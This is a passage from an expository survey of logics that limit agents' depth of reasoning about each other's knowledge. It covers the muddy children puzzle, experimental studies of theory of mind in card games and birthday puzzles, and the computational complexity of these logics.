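| v | No | 0 | No |

At w, b does not know p because he cannot rule out v, and a knows that he does not know it. Now someone announces "c knows that c knows p", which has depth 2. At w, b is deep enough to understand this, so he loses his arrow to v and learns p. Agent a is too shallow, and her only arrow from w still leads to w. But b now knows p at w, so a knows that b knows p. This is called knowledge leakage, because a has found out what b learned from an announcement that she could not understand.

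In DPAL, a cannot tell the heard copy of w from the unheard copy, where b still considers v possible, so a does not know that b knows p.

The muddy children are a more familiar case. Suppose all three are muddy, and a, b and c have depths 2, 1 and 0. Someone announces that b knows that c does not know she is muddy. If a were clean, this would be false, because b could not rule out that he was clean too, in which case c would know she was muddy. So a, who has depth 2, works out that she is muddy. The announcement is too deep for b, but under the asymmetric update he still comes to know that a has worked out the answer.

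### How deep must the muddy children be?

To find out how much depth the puzzle needs, Arthaud and Rinard let the children speak in turn. With three muddy children, c announces that she does not know she is muddy, then b announces the same about himself, and the question is whether a then knows that she is muddy. In symbols, where ⟨ψ⟩φ means that ψ is true and φ holds after its announcement, this is

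⟨¬K_c m_c⟩⟨¬K_b m_b⟩K_a m_a.

The father's remark that at least one child is muddy doesn't mention anyone's knowledge, so it has depth 0 and every child can take it in without using any depth. The two announcements each have depth 1. Suppose again that a, b and c have depths 2, 1 and 0 at every world. The table shows the copies where every announcement so far has been heard.

| Event | Worlds left among these copies | Depths of a, b, c there | Worlds in the whole model |
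|---|---|---|---|
| The father has spoken | 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110, 111 | 2, 1, 0 | 7 |
| c does not know | 010, 011, 100, 101, 110, 111 | 1, 0, 0 | 13 |
| b does not know | 100, 101, 110, 111 | 0, 0, 0 | 23 |

Child c's announcement rules out 001, where she would have seen two clean faces. Child b takes this in, so at 011 he would now know that he is muddy. His announcement therefore rules out 010 and 011. Child a has taken in both announcements, and she knows that she is muddy because she is muddy in all four remaining worlds. She has just used the fact that b could not work out his answer, but she does not know that fact because she has no depth left.

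Child c cannot take in her own announcement, which is odd if she says it aloud. It is less odd if the announcements represent children not stepping forward, since a child can stand still without considering what the others will infer from it.

With the eager update, child a would also solve the puzzle, but b would end with depth −1 and c with depth −2. Child c would no longer know that the other two have mud on their faces, even though she can see them.

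If a had depth 1, the first announcement would use it up. She would miss b's announcement, so she could not rule out 011 and would not know whether she was muddy. Arthaud and Rinard give a general lower bound for DPAL, under which a can solve the puzzle with k muddy children only if she has depth at least k − 1 and knows that she does. With three muddy children, she needs a depth of at least 2.

They also give a condition that is enough for a to succeed, under all three kinds of update. For three children it is

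K_a(P_a^2 ∧ K_b(P_b^1 ∧ K_c P_c^0)).

Child a must know that she has depth at least 2 and that b knows he has depth at least 1. The chain ends with c knowing that she has depth at least 0, which is always true. For k children, the required depth likewise falls by one at each step of the chain.

The two conditions leave a gap because the lower bound does not constrain b's depth. In a longer version of the paper, Arthaud and Rinard add a requirement on the other children's depths, but for three children it requires only that b have depth at least 0, which is always true. Yet b's depth matters. If he had depth 0 at 011, he would miss c's announcement there and would not know that he was muddy. He would then say "I don't know" at both 011 and 111, so a would learn nothing from his answer.

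Working through the updates in DPAL gives an exact condition for three children. Child a finds out that she is muddy if and only if

- she has depth at least 2 at 111, the actual world;
- she has depth at least 1 at 011, the world where only she is clean;
- b has depth at least 1 at 011.

If each child's depth is the same at every world, this amounts to a depth of 2 for a and 1 for b, and the sufficient condition requires nothing more. If depths vary between worlds, the sufficient condition is stronger than necessary, because it also requires b to have depth at least 1 at 111, 101 and 001, where his depth makes no difference to a.

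The exact condition also shows that "and knows that she does" is too strong when children can be unsure of their own depth. Child a can succeed with depth 2 at 111 and only depth 1 at 011, even though she then does not know she has depth 2. She never needs the second unit of depth at 011, because b's announcement would be false there. The same happens with two muddy children if a has depth 1 at 11 and depth 0 at 01. The published lower bound is therefore correct for children who know their own depth, but not in general.

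Varying depths let a be suitably cautious. Suppose she considers a version of 011 possible where b has depth 0. Agent b would say "I don't know" there too, so a cannot rule it out and remains unsure whether she is muddy. However, DPAL is a logic of knowledge, so a can be unsure of b's depth but never wrong about it. Arthaud and Rinard suggest that their work could be adapted to weaker logics by dropping axioms. A logic of belief would be needed for an agent like Konolige's wise man, who may misjudge what his colleague can do.

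The number k − 1 is natural, since a has to think about what b would think about what c would know, but in DPAL it comes from counting announcements rather than levels of thought. Suppose somebody remarks, before the children speak, that the father knows it is teatime. The remark has depth 1 and is unrelated to the mud, yet it lowers a's depth from 2 to 1, and she then fails to solve the puzzle.

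### Limiting chains of agents instead

An older approach limits reasoning itself. Kaneko and Suzuki (2002), in *Bounded interpersonal inferences and decision making*, asked how far players of a game must think about each other's decisions to predict them and choose their own. In their logic, an epistemic structure lists the chains of agents along which beliefs may be nested. If the structure contains the chain (a, b, c), it must also contain (a, b), (a) and the empty chain. Kaneko and Suzuki (2003), in *Epistemic models of shallow depths and decision making in games*, call such restricted nesting "shallow depth" and develop ways to prove results about it by cutting up models and joining the parts.

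The logic GL_EF uses two sets of chains of agents, E and F. E determines which beliefs agents can have, and F, a subset of E, determines which inferences they can make. Suppose E contains (a, b) but F contains only (a) and the empty chain. Then a can believe that b believes p and that b believes p → q, but she cannot infer that b believes q, because F does not allow her to reason in b's place. If F also contains (a, b), she can make the inference.

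Chains of agents can limit reasoning more precisely than a single depth number. In Arthaud and Rinard's logic, an agent a of depth 2 can think about what b knows about c's knowledge, what c knows about b's, and what either knows about a's. In GL_EF, a modeller can allow some of these chains and exclude others. But she fixes E and F once for the whole logic. No formula in it can express how deeply b can reason, so a cannot wonder about b's depth.

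Kline uses GL_EF to find out exactly what a child needs for the muddy children puzzle when all three are muddy. A child who believes that she is muddy raises her hand. Child a starts with a few beliefs:

- b believes that c believes that at least one child is muddy;
- if a is clean, b believes that a is clean, and b believes that c likewise notices if a or b is clean;
- b raises his hand if he believes he is muddy, and b believes that c does the same.

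Agent a cannot conclude anything from this at the first request. When no hand goes up, she adds the belief that b believes c has not raised her hand. Putting herself in b's place, she reasons that if a and b were both clean, c would have raised her hand, so b believes that a or b is muddy. When no hand goes up at the second request, she adds the belief that b has not raised his hand. If she were clean, b would have seen this, concluded that he was muddy and raised his hand. She therefore concludes that she is muddy and raises her hand at the third request.

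The list does not include a's belief that b and c are muddy, which she gets from looking at them but does not use in her argument.

With the beliefs that Kline allows, any solution takes at least three stages. Every three-stage solution uses all the beliefs listed above, adds the same two observations in the same order, and requires child a to reason along the chain (a, b, c). With n children, a chain of length n suffices. Kline's result agrees with Arthaud and Rinard's, although he calls the three-child chain depth 3 because he counts a's own belief, and they get depth 2 because they count only the levels inside what a knows.

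DPAL and GL_EF differ in what they require of b. In DPAL, b must be deep enough at 011, because a can know that she is muddy only if his announcement actually rules that world out. In GL_EF, what a can conclude depends only on her own beliefs and on the chains that start with her, so she concludes that she is muddy even if b is incapable of thinking about c. Her conclusion is correct here, but she would also reach it if she were clean.

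Kline updates the agents' beliefs outside the logic. Between requests, a may add only one new belief, and she must add the one about b's view of c before the one about b's own inaction. Without this rule, she could add both after the first request and raise her hand at the second, before b had had time to react to what c did. The rule represents the idea that a child needs one stage to think about each observation, but it is not part of GL_EF, which has no measure of how long thinking takes.

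Some kinds of mutual understanding are possible even when a logic limits the nesting of beliefs. The philosopher David Lewis describes a conversation in which one person has to leave and says he will come back to the same place tomorrow. Both people expect his return, and each expects the other to expect it, perhaps for one or two more levels. Hu and Kaneko (2024), in *Epistemic Logic of Reciprocal Empathy*, model this with an operator for what a person perceives in a shared situation. Their model needs a nesting bound of at least 3. The perception takes one level, and two more let a person move into the other's position and back into his own, where he finds the same perception again. From there the pattern would repeat forever. People with only three levels can therefore grasp a situation that would generate endless levels of expectation, although they can state only the first few.

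### What stays ideal

An agent in Arthaud and Rinard's logic still reasons perfectly within her depth. The logic keeps one of the four closure principles of standard epistemic logic unchanged and adds only a condition on depth to the other three.

| Principle | When it holds for agent a |
|---|---|
| Closure under known implication | Always |
| Closure under valid implication, from φ to ψ | If a has depth at least d(ψ) |
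| Closure under equivalence, from φ to ψ | If a has depth at least d(ψ) |
| Knowledge of a logical truth φ | If a has depth at least d(φ) |

Propositional tautologies contain no knowledge operators, so they have depth 0 and every agent knows all of them, however long they are. Formulas of arithmetic don't contain knowledge operators either, so an agent of depth 0 who knows the axioms also knows every theorem that follows from them. An agent can miss a formula only because it nests too many knowledge operators for her depth, and then she misses it however simple it is. For example, an agent of depth 0 does not know "b knows p or b does not know p".

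The condition on depth also doesn't measure how hard a conclusion was to reach, because the clause for knowledge checks the depth of φ, not of the reasoning that leads to it. If a modeller starts from the single world 111, a child of depth 0 knows that she is muddy, because "I am muddy" isn't about anyone's beliefs and so has depth 0. DPAL only partly compensates for this, by making announcements use up agents' depth.

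Agents also take each other to be perfect reasoners about the facts. If φ and ψ do not mention knowledge and φ implies ψ, then K_b φ → K_b ψ is valid. This formula has depth 1, so every agent of depth 1 or more knows it. Such an agent can doubt whether b is able to think about c's knowledge, but she cannot doubt that b knows ψ if he knows φ, even if the shortest proof of ψ from φ is a million pages long.

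GL_EF has a similar weakness, because an agent's beliefs are closed under classical consequence wherever F allows her to reason. *Semantics for intuitionistic epistemic logics of shallow depths for game theory* (Suzuki 2013) replaces classical logic with intuitionistic logic, which accepts only constructive proofs and does not, for example, allow the step from ¬¬p to p. The players can draw fewer conclusions, but they still draw every conclusion that intuitionistic logic permits.

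These logics do not model the slow child b at 010. His three premises all have depth 0, and m_b follows from them in both classical and intuitionistic logic, so b knows that he is muddy as soon as his father has spoken, however small his depth. If he stands still because he has not finished reasoning, a child with enough depth to interpret this will misread him just as she would in standard DEL.

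## Do people reason about each other as the bounded models predict?

In Arthaud and Rinard's logic, the modeller decides how deeply each muddy child can reason. Only experiments can show whether people have such limits and what they are. Psychologists call the ability to attribute knowledge and beliefs to others theory of mind. Its order is the number of times a person switches to someone else's perspective within one line of reasoning.

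Verbrugge (2009), in *Logic and Social Cognition*, describes a children's lecture in which Ann, Bob and Carol each held one of three cards, red, white and blue, and saw only their own. Ann asked Bob whether he had the red one. Bob held blue, and before answering he said that he now knew everybody's card. Ann would not have asked if she had held red, so she had white and Carol had red. Bob needed only first-order theory of mind, which children can usually manage by age eight. Verbrugge notes that children between eight and ten often have great difficulty applying second-order theory of mind in games.

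### A card game against perfect players

In *Does Amy Know Ben Knows You Know Your Cards?*, Zhang, Huang and Holliday (2021) tested adults on a harder game, Aces and Eights. The deck has four aces and four eights. Each of three players gets two cards, which the other two can see but she cannot, and the last two cards lie face down. For up to three rounds, the players take turns in a fixed order to say whether they know their own cards. A player who sees all four cards of one rank knows at once that she has two of the other. Any other player has to work out her cards from what the others say.

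Zhang and colleagues recruited 306 people online. They excluded three because of faulty data and 92 for failing attention checks, giving answers that the rules made impossible or taking too long, which left 211. Each participant played ten games against two computer players, Amy and Ben, and knew that they never made mistakes. To win, a participant had to give the right answer on every turn. "I know" counted as wrong if the participant did not have enough information, even if they named the right cards. On average, participants won 4.16 of their ten games.

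### Keeping part of the model in view

Standard DEL represents the game with 19 worlds, one for each way of dealing the three hands. A string such as AAA888 stands for a world where the participant has AA, Amy has A8 and Ben has 88. When a player says "I don't know", the update deletes the worlds where that player would have known.

The model that Zhang and colleagues propose, SUWEB (stochastic update with epistemic bound), adds three parameters.

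- The epistemic level, from 0 to 4, limits how much of the model a participant has in view. She starts with the worlds that fit the cards she sees. At level ℓ she also has every world that she can reach from these by following at most ℓ arrows, whichever players the arrows belong to. From level 1 up, the worlds that take all ℓ arrows to reach are peripheral, and the others are interior. A peripheral world has no outgoing arrows, so it shows which cards the players hold but not what they know, and no announcement can delete it.
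- The update probability is the chance that she deletes an interior world when an announcement rules it out.
- The noise is the chance that she says "I know" while she still considers several worlds possible. If she has no worlds left, she says "I know" or "I don't know" with equal probability.

Suppose the deal is AAA888 and the players speak in the order Ben, participant, Amy. The participant sees one ace and three eights, so she holds either AA or A8. At level 1 her model contains eight worlds, but only AAA888 and A8A888 are interior. At level 2 it contains sixteen, of which eight are interior. The table assumes an update probability of 1 and no noise.

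| Announcement | Effect at level 1 | Effect at level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ben doesn't know | None | Deletes AAAA88, where he would see four aces |
| The participant doesn't know | None | Deletes AA8888, where she would see four eights |
| Amy knows | Deletes both AAA888 and A8A888 | Deletes A8A888 but not AAA888 |

Amy sees AA and 88, so at first she could have AA, A8 or 88. At level 2, the participant understands that Amy can rule out AA from Ben's answer and 88 from the participant's. She also sees that Amy would still be unsure if the participant had A8. When Amy says that she knows her cards, the participant concludes that she herself has AA, and she can say so on her next turn. At level 1, the participant cannot see how Amy could know, whether the participant has AA or A8. She has no possible worlds left and has to guess.

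With an update probability below 1, a participant at level 2 can fail too. Her solution requires four deletions: the three in the table, and that of AAA8A8, which explains why Ben knows his cards in the next round. If the update probability is 0.9, she makes all four with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. (She can also reach the answer by luck if two of her mistakes cancel out.)

### Which model fits best?

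Zhang and colleagues compared SUWEB with three simpler models.

| Model | Limited level? | Source of mistakes | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy DEL | No | Guessing | Poor at predicting which games people find hard |
| SUWNB (no bound) | No | Failing to delete single worlds | Misses the drop in accuracy above level 1 |
| SIWEB (stochastic intake) | Yes | Ignoring whole announcements | Better than SUWEB on games that need level 1, but worse overall |
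| SUWEB | Yes | Failing to delete single worlds | Best overall |

The evidence for a limited level comes from model comparison and from people's accuracy. AIC and BIC are statistical criteria that compare models and penalise extra parameters. AIC clearly favours SUWEB, but BIC does not separate it from SUWNB. Accuracy is better evidence. Zhang and colleagues grouped the games by the lowest level at which a player who makes no random mistakes is sure to win. People did much better on games that need level 0 or 1 than on games that need a higher level, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between levels 2, 3 and 4. SUWNB does not reproduce this drop, although it also allows for failures in long chains of deletions.

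SUWEB estimated that over 45% of participants were at level 1 and 15% at level 4, where a player takes the whole model into account. The levels roughly follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1.87. Economists who study how players reason about each other in games had estimated a mean of about 1.5, but Zhang and colleagues found more people at level 1 than a Poisson distribution with either mean would predict.

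### Counting switches of perspective

*Predictive Theory of Mind Models Based on Public Announcement Logic* (Top, Jonker and colleagues, 2024) objects that SUWEB's levels don't limit theory of mind. A level limits how many worlds a participant considers, but not how often she changes perspective. The arrows between interior worlds still allow her to think about what Amy thinks Ben thinks Amy thinks, and so on without end.

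Their own logic, TOMPAL, evaluates each formula from the perspective of an agent i who has an order l. For knowledge, the clause is:

M, (w, (i, l)) ⊨ K_j φ if and only if M, (v, (j, l′)) ⊨ φ for every v with w R_j v that j has not ruled out at order l′.

Here l′ = l if j is the same agent as i, and l′ = l − 1 if not. Thinking about her own knowledge therefore uses up nothing, and each switch to another agent uses up one order. To reason about K_a K_a K_b K_b K_b K_a p, agent a needs only order 2, because she switches to b and back to herself. (Arthaud and Rinard would count every operator.)

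An announcement removes a world for agent i at order l, rather than for everyone, if the announced formula is false in that world from that perspective. Amy can therefore rule out a world at order 3 and still consider it possible at order 1. An agent of order 0 ignores any announcement about what others know.

When an agent of order 0 considers what b knows, this clause switches to b at order −1, where there are no worlds. Every formula is then true at all of b's worlds, so the agent takes b to know everything, contradictions included. Top and colleagues compare this with young children who think their parents are all-knowing. The comparison seems weak, since a child who thinks her mother knows where the ball is does not think her mother knows that it is both in the box and not in it. The card game cannot test this feature, because the agents who have it ignore everything Amy and Ben say.

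SUWEB has a similar oddity. At level 0, a participant considers only worlds that differ in her own cards. By the definitions, Amy and Ben know their cards in all of these worlds, so the first "I don't know" from either of them eliminates every world she is considering.

Top and colleagues fitted TOMPAL to the same 211 participants without allowing for random mistakes. They estimated how common each order is in the population, and included a guessing model in which each person gives each possible answer with a fixed probability. On average, a participant's best-fitting model matched 72% of her answers. Guessing accounted for less than 1% of the population. Order 2 was the most common, at just over 35%, though Top and colleagues call this a majority. Another 14% fitted order 5 best, the order needed to solve every game.

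### Why the two analyses disagree

Most of the shift from level 1 to order 2 comes from how the analyses treat mistakes, rather than from the new way of counting. When Top and colleagues applied their statistical method to Zhang and colleagues' bounded structures, with an update probability of 1 and no noise, they still placed over 40% of the participants at level 2.

The main reason is that a player can win many of the hardest games by saying "I don't know" on every turn. SUWEB sometimes outputs "I know", either because of noise or because it guesses when it has no worlds left. Top and colleagues' models always output "I don't know" in that case. Many people whom SUWEB places at level 3 or 4 could therefore be second-order reasoners who say "I don't know" when they are lost. The analyses also differ in that Zhang and colleagues fitted whole games, while Top and colleagues fitted single answers.

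The deal AAA888 shows that a right answer can reveal little about how a participant reasons. Suppose the participant now speaks first, followed by Amy and then Ben. On her second turn, Amy says she knows her cards. A perfect reasoner learns nothing from this, because Amy would know her own cards by then whether the participant had AA or A8. The participant's right answer is "I don't know" in all three rounds.

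In TOMPAL, a participant of order 2 assumes that Amy is of order 1. Such an Amy could not make full use of the participant's second "I don't know", so if the participant had A8, Amy would still be unsure. The participant therefore concludes that her own cards are AA. They are, but she is right only by luck, and her answer counts as wrong. In the bounded structures, a participant at level 2 cannot make sense of the announcements. She loses all her interior worlds, says "I don't know" and wins.

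The participant underestimates Amy and so reads too much into her answer, whereas child a reads too much into the slow child b's silence by overestimating him. Yet the participants knew that Amy was a perfect reasoner. TOMPAL cannot represent someone who believes this but cannot follow Amy's reasoning, because it sets Amy's order one below the participant's.

### Puzzles that are hard to guess

For a puzzle where guessing seldom works, Minculescu, Top and colleagues, in *How Well Do People Perform on Novel Logic Puzzles*, turned to "Cheryl's Birthday" in an experiment published in 2025. Cheryl gives Albert and Bernard a list of ten dates. She tells Albert only the month of her birthday and Bernard only the day. In the second-order version, the dates are:

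- May 17 and 18;
- June 14;
- July 16 and 18;
- August 15, 16 and 17;
- September 14 and 15.

Albert says that he doesn't know the birthday. June has only one date, so he would know the birthday if it were in June. Bernard then says that he didn't know at first but now does. Eliminating June 14 leaves September 14 as the only date on the 14th and doesn't affect any other day, so the birthday is September 14. The solver has to take the perspective of Bernard, who is taking Albert's.

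Forty-nine students had 45 minutes to solve eight puzzles, two of each order, with pen and paper. Some puzzles replaced the birthday with a coffee order, a toy or a friend's hair. Each puzzle had twelve possible answers, so the chance of guessing correctly was 8.3%. The results are for the 42 students who finished.

| Order | What Albert and Bernard say | Correct | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bernard knows the birthday | 82.1% | 131 seconds |
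| 2 | Albert doesn't know it; Bernard didn't, but now does | 51.2% | 194 seconds |
| 3 | Albert knows that Bernard doesn't know it; Bernard didn't, but now does | 34.5% | 258 seconds |
| 4 | Bernard knows that Albert knows that Bernard doesn't know it; Albert didn't, but now does | 2.4% | 262 seconds |

The fall in accuracy fits a limit on nesting, although the decline is gradual and half the answers to second-order puzzles were already wrong. At order 4, two of 84 answers were correct, while guessing would give about seven. This suggests that many students followed a line of thought that led to the wrong date rather than guessing.

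*Cutting Cheryl's Birthday cake* (Minculescu, 2024), a master's thesis on the same experiment, suggests that when people hear a statement that is too complex for them, they remove knowledge operators until they can process what is left. For instance, they might treat "I know that you know that I don't know" as "You know that I don't know". A model that cuts statements down to second order captured patterns in the students' answers that neither perfect reasoning nor informed guessing explained, and cutting from the front fitted the answers better than cutting from the back. Such cutting may also explain why students spent no longer on fourth-order puzzles than on third-order ones, since they would have been solving a simpler puzzle.

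If this is right, the logics of limited nesting misdescribe what happens when an announcement is too deeply nested for an agent. In Arthaud and Rinard's main logic, the agent does not take in the announcement. Minculescu's solver cuts it down to a different announcement, takes that in, and may draw a confident conclusion from it. Minculescu leaves adding such cutting to a logic of public announcements for later work.

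### False-belief tasks

Psychologists usually test children's theory of mind with stories. In the Sally-Anne task, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves the marble to a box. Children over four tend to say correctly that Sally believes the marble is in the basket, while younger children tend to report their own belief, that it is in the box.

DEL can represent the story, but it needs an action model that covers what each character thinks is happening. In *Towards a logical formalisation of Theory of Mind*, Solaki and Velázquez-Quesada doubt that people keep such complex models in mind. Their model stores only a sequence of states, each recording where the objects are and who can see whom and what. Each event adds a new state to the end.

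| State | Event | Marble | Sally sees | Anne sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | In Sally's hand | Anne, the marble | Sally, the marble |
| 2 | Sally puts the marble in the basket | Basket | Anne, the marble | Sally, the marble |
| 3 | Sally leaves | Basket | Neither | The marble |
| 4 | Anne moves the marble | Box | Neither | The marble |

The clause for belief is the main part of the definition. To evaluate "a₁ believes that a₂ believes … that aₖ believes that the object is in place c", one searches backwards from the latest state for one where a₁ sees a₂, a₂ sees the next agent, and so on, and aₖ sees the object. The formula is true if the object was in place c in the first such state found, and false if there is no such state.

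Sally last saw the marble in state 2, so she believes it is in the basket. Anne sees it now, so she believes it is in the box. Anne last saw Sally looking at it in state 2, so Anne believes that Sally believes it is in the basket.

The model also handles a second-order task. John puts some chocolate in a drawer and leaves, and Mary moves it to a box. John then peeks into the room and sees the chocolate in the box, but Mary doesn't notice him. Mary last saw John looking at the chocolate when it was in the drawer, so she wrongly believes that he believes it is still there. John can see Mary looking at it in the box, so he correctly believes that she believes it is there.

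The model reproduces the correct answers to both tasks and may explain why some questions are harder than others. Solaki and Velázquez-Quesada argue that people may fail because they have to hold earlier states in working memory. Finding what Mary believes about John's belief requires going back three states, while finding what John believes about Mary's belief requires no search, although both questions have the same level of nesting. A limit on nesting alone would predict no difference in difficulty, so an experiment could test the memory explanation by comparing the two questions.

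The model does not yet reproduce the mistakes, because its clause gives a definite answer for any number of nested beliefs. Solaki and Velázquez-Quesada suggest representing young children's answers with a function that specifies whose perspective an agent uses when reasoning about each of the other agents. A child who uses her own perspective for everyone will say that Sally believes the marble is in the box.

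The model avoids logical omniscience only because its agents hold no complex beliefs. They can believe that the marble is in the box, but not that it is in the box or the basket, so they have nothing to draw conclusions from. Solaki's dissertation extends the model to beliefs people form through communication and lets agents represent the same situation differently.

### Crediting others with one's own premises

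Adults also confuse what they know with what somebody else knows. In *Naïve epistemics*, Bio and Khemlani (2026) gave participants problems about a scavenger hunt. In one, Taylor is in the study and the library is locked. Taylor knows that if there is a globe in the library, the password is "pear". There is in fact a globe in the library. Participants had to build a sentence to state what followed, if anything.

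The password is "pear", but nothing suggests that Taylor knows it, because Taylor can't see the globe. Yet participants attributed such knowledge or belief to the agent in 33% of the problems where the agent had no access to the evidence. They did so in 54% of the problems where the agent was in the same room as the evidence, though the attribution is more reasonable there. In further experiments, people made this mistake even when told outright that the agent did not know about the object.

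Bio and Khemlani call these mistakes omniscience errors, but the errors differ from logical omniscience in standard DEL. A standard agent credits Taylor with every consequence of what Taylor knows, whereas these participants credited Taylor with a premise that only the participants knew. Limits on inference or nesting do not explain this error, because they would lead people to attribute too few conclusions to others. The proposed explanation is that people build a single mental picture, label it as Taylor's knowledge, and then add the globe to it instead of starting a separate picture of the facts.

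### What can the data separate?

Guessing is the easiest explanation to test. Pure guessing fits very few of the card players and cannot explain the results for fourth-order birthday puzzles. Occasional guessing is harder to detect in Aces and Eights, because "I don't know" is so often the correct answer. Top and colleagues recommend using only games in which a player must eventually say "I know" to win.

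A limit on nesting is harder to distinguish from ordinary failures of inference. SUWNB represents such failures by giving every deletion the same chance of success. If people become less reliable as they keep more worlds in mind, a model with no limit on nesting might also reproduce the drop in accuracy. In the example above, going from level 1 to level 2 raises the number of worlds from eight to sixteen. Unlike Solaki's logic, none of the four models has a capacity that runs down with use.

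Minculescu and colleagues acknowledge that the birthday puzzles have the same weakness, because higher-order puzzles also contain more complex sentences and take more steps to solve. They suggest keeping the number of steps fixed. They also cite three earlier experiments in which people were slower and less accurate on tasks about someone's mental states than on otherwise identical tasks. These experiments are evidence that taking another perspective adds some difficulty of its own, but they do not show that people have a fixed maximum order.

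Doubt about other players' rationality can also look like a limit on a person's own reasoning. In *Logical Omniscience at the Laboratory* (Bayer and Renou, 2016), people played a computerised version of the muddy children puzzle that controlled for their beliefs about each other's rationality. On average they managed two to three steps of reasoning, more than in studies of the same game without such controls. This suggests that some apparent failures of reasoning are reasonable doubts about other people, although other differences between the experiments may have contributed to the gap.

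Participants in the card game and the birthday puzzles were told that the characters make no mistakes. These tasks therefore measure how well people follow a perfect reasoner, and provide no evidence about how people allow for someone else's limits, which Solaki's attributions and Konolige's rule sets are meant to describe.

A small change to the card game would test whether people allow for each other's limits. The deal would again be AAA888, with Ben speaking first, but the experimenter would tell participants that Amy ignores what the others say. Amy would then answer "I don't know". Participants who treated her as a perfect reasoner would wrongly conclude that they themselves had A8, whereas those who allowed for her limits would remain unsure.

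## Does limiting the agents make the logic easier to compute with?

The card game Aces and Eights has only 19 possible deals, so a computer using standard DEL can work through a game almost instantly. Yet the participants in Zhang and colleagues' experiment lost more games than they won. How hard a problem is for the agents in a model is therefore separate from how hard it is for the modeller. The time and memory in Solaki's logic are those of the agents. The modeller may want to check whether a formula is true in a given model (model checking), determine whether any model makes it true (satisfiability), or find a series of events that leads to a desired result (planning).

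Some limits on the agents' reasoning make these tasks easier, but others add work because the modeller has to keep track of who has reached which limit.

### How hard is the standard logic?

Computer scientists classify problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of the input:

- P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size.
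- NP contains the problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one takes much longer.
- PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs.
- EXPTIME contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time, which may double with every symbol added to the input.

Each class includes the ones before it. A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and complete if it is also in the class itself. If P and NP differ, as most computer scientists believe, no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm.

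For standard epistemic logic with two or more agents, satisfiability is PSPACE-complete, with or without public announcements. Adding an operator for common knowledge makes it EXPTIME-complete (Engesser, Herzig and Perrotin, 2024, *Towards Epistemic-Doxastic Planning with Observation and Revision*). Model checking is much easier. It is P-complete even with announcements, because an announcement can delete worlds but never adds any.

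Applying u action models with e events each to a model with n worlds can produce a model with as many as n × eᵘ worlds. In *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, Van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik (2018) studied a problem they call dynamic belief update, which is to answer a question such as "Does Sally believe that the marble is in the basket?" after a sequence of action models has been applied to a starting model. They proved that this problem is PSPACE-complete, even for S5 or KD45 models.

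The proof reduces a known PSPACE-complete problem to one about agents' beliefs. The known problem is to decide whether a statement such as "for some value of x₁ and every value of x₂, x₁ ∨ x₂ is true" holds. The proof assigns an agent to each variable and uses the events to build a model with one group of worlds for every combination of truth values. Agent 1's arrows lead between groups that differ only in the value of x₁, so "agent 1 considers it possible that" expresses "for some value of x₁". Likewise, "agent 2 believes that" expresses "for every value of x₂".

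### When limits add to the work

Limiting each agent's depth doesn't change the complexity of satisfiability. Arthaud and Rinard prove that it is still PSPACE-complete for two or more agents. They split each K_a φ into its two conditions, one on a's depth and one on the worlds she considers possible. This lengthens the formula only moderately. An existing algorithm for the standard logic can then test whether the formula is satisfiable, with extra checks that no agent has two depths at once.

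Announcements make a difference, and the best-behaved kind is the hardest to compute with.

| Type of announcement | Effect on the model's size | Model checking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Never grows | P-complete |
| Eager (agents can end up knowing nothing) | Never grows | P-complete |
| Asymmetric (knowledge can leak) | Never grows | P-complete |
| DPAL (neither defect) | Grows up to fourfold each time | NP-hard, in EXPTIME |

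DPAL's models grow with each announcement because they keep a copy of every world to represent the announcement not being heard. If an agent cannot tell k worlds apart, the model contains k² arrows between them. After an announcement there can be 2k worlds and 4k² arrows. In the muddy children puzzle, two announcements enlarged the model in this way from 7 worlds to 23.

The proof of NP-hardness shows that the difficulty comes from the limits themselves. Suppose we want to know whether some truth values for x₁ and x₂ make a propositional formula true. We start with a single world where agent 1 has depth 3, agent 2 has depth 4 and agent 0 has depth 0. Someone then announces two trivial truths, the first with four nested knowledge operators and the second with three. Both are about a further agent, who is deep enough for them to be true. Each announcement doubles the number of worlds, and the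 agents' depths differ between the copies.

| Copy of the world | Agent 1's depth | Agent 2's depth | Values of x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both announcements heard | 0 | 0 | False, false |
| Only the first heard | 3 | 0 | True, false |
| Only the second heard | 0 | 1 | False, true |
| Neither heard | 3 | 4 | True, true |

If a depth of at least 1 stands for "true", the four copies cover every combination of truth values for x₁ and x₂. Agent 0 is too shallow to tell the copies apart. To solve the original problem, we replace x₁ with "agent 1 has depth at least 1", do the same for x₂, and check whether agent 0 considers the resulting formula possible. With n variables, n announcements produce 2ⁿ worlds. In standard DEL, these announcements would change nothing, because they carry no information.

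DPAL is also harder to axiomatise. A set of axioms is sound if it proves only valid formulas and complete if it proves all of them. Arthaud and Rinard give a sound and complete set for the eager announcements but only a sound one for DPAL. One axiom that they cannot keep is composition, which merges two announcements into one:

[φ][ψ]χ ↔ [φ ∧ [φ]ψ]χ.

It fails because in DPAL the way a speaker divides up information matters.

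The axioms about what agents know after an announcement are incomplete too. One covers an agent who is sure to be deep enough for the announcement, and another covers some agents who may be too shallow. Neither covers what a knows about b's knowledge when a is too shallow and b is sure to be deep enough. A modeller would want a logic with different depths for this kind of case.

### Which limits make belief updating tractable?

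Van de Pol and colleagues wanted to know why updating beliefs is hard. Many researchers had suspected higher-order reasoning, and the proof of PSPACE-hardness might seem to support them, because its questions contain more nested beliefs as the number of variables grows. To test this, they used parameterised complexity, which measures how the running time depends on a chosen feature of the input as well as on its size. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if an algorithm solves it in time

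f(k) × p(n),

where k measures the feature, n is the size of the input, p is a polynomial and f can be any computable function. For example, one can test whether a propositional formula is satisfiable by trying every combination of truth values. With k variables this takes 2ᵏ checks, which is manageable for a very long formula with few variables.

They considered seven features:

- the number of agents;
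- the number of atoms;
- the number of action models, which is the number of updates;
- the largest number of events in an action model;
- the length of the longest precondition;
- the length of the question;
- the order of the question, meaning its modal depth.

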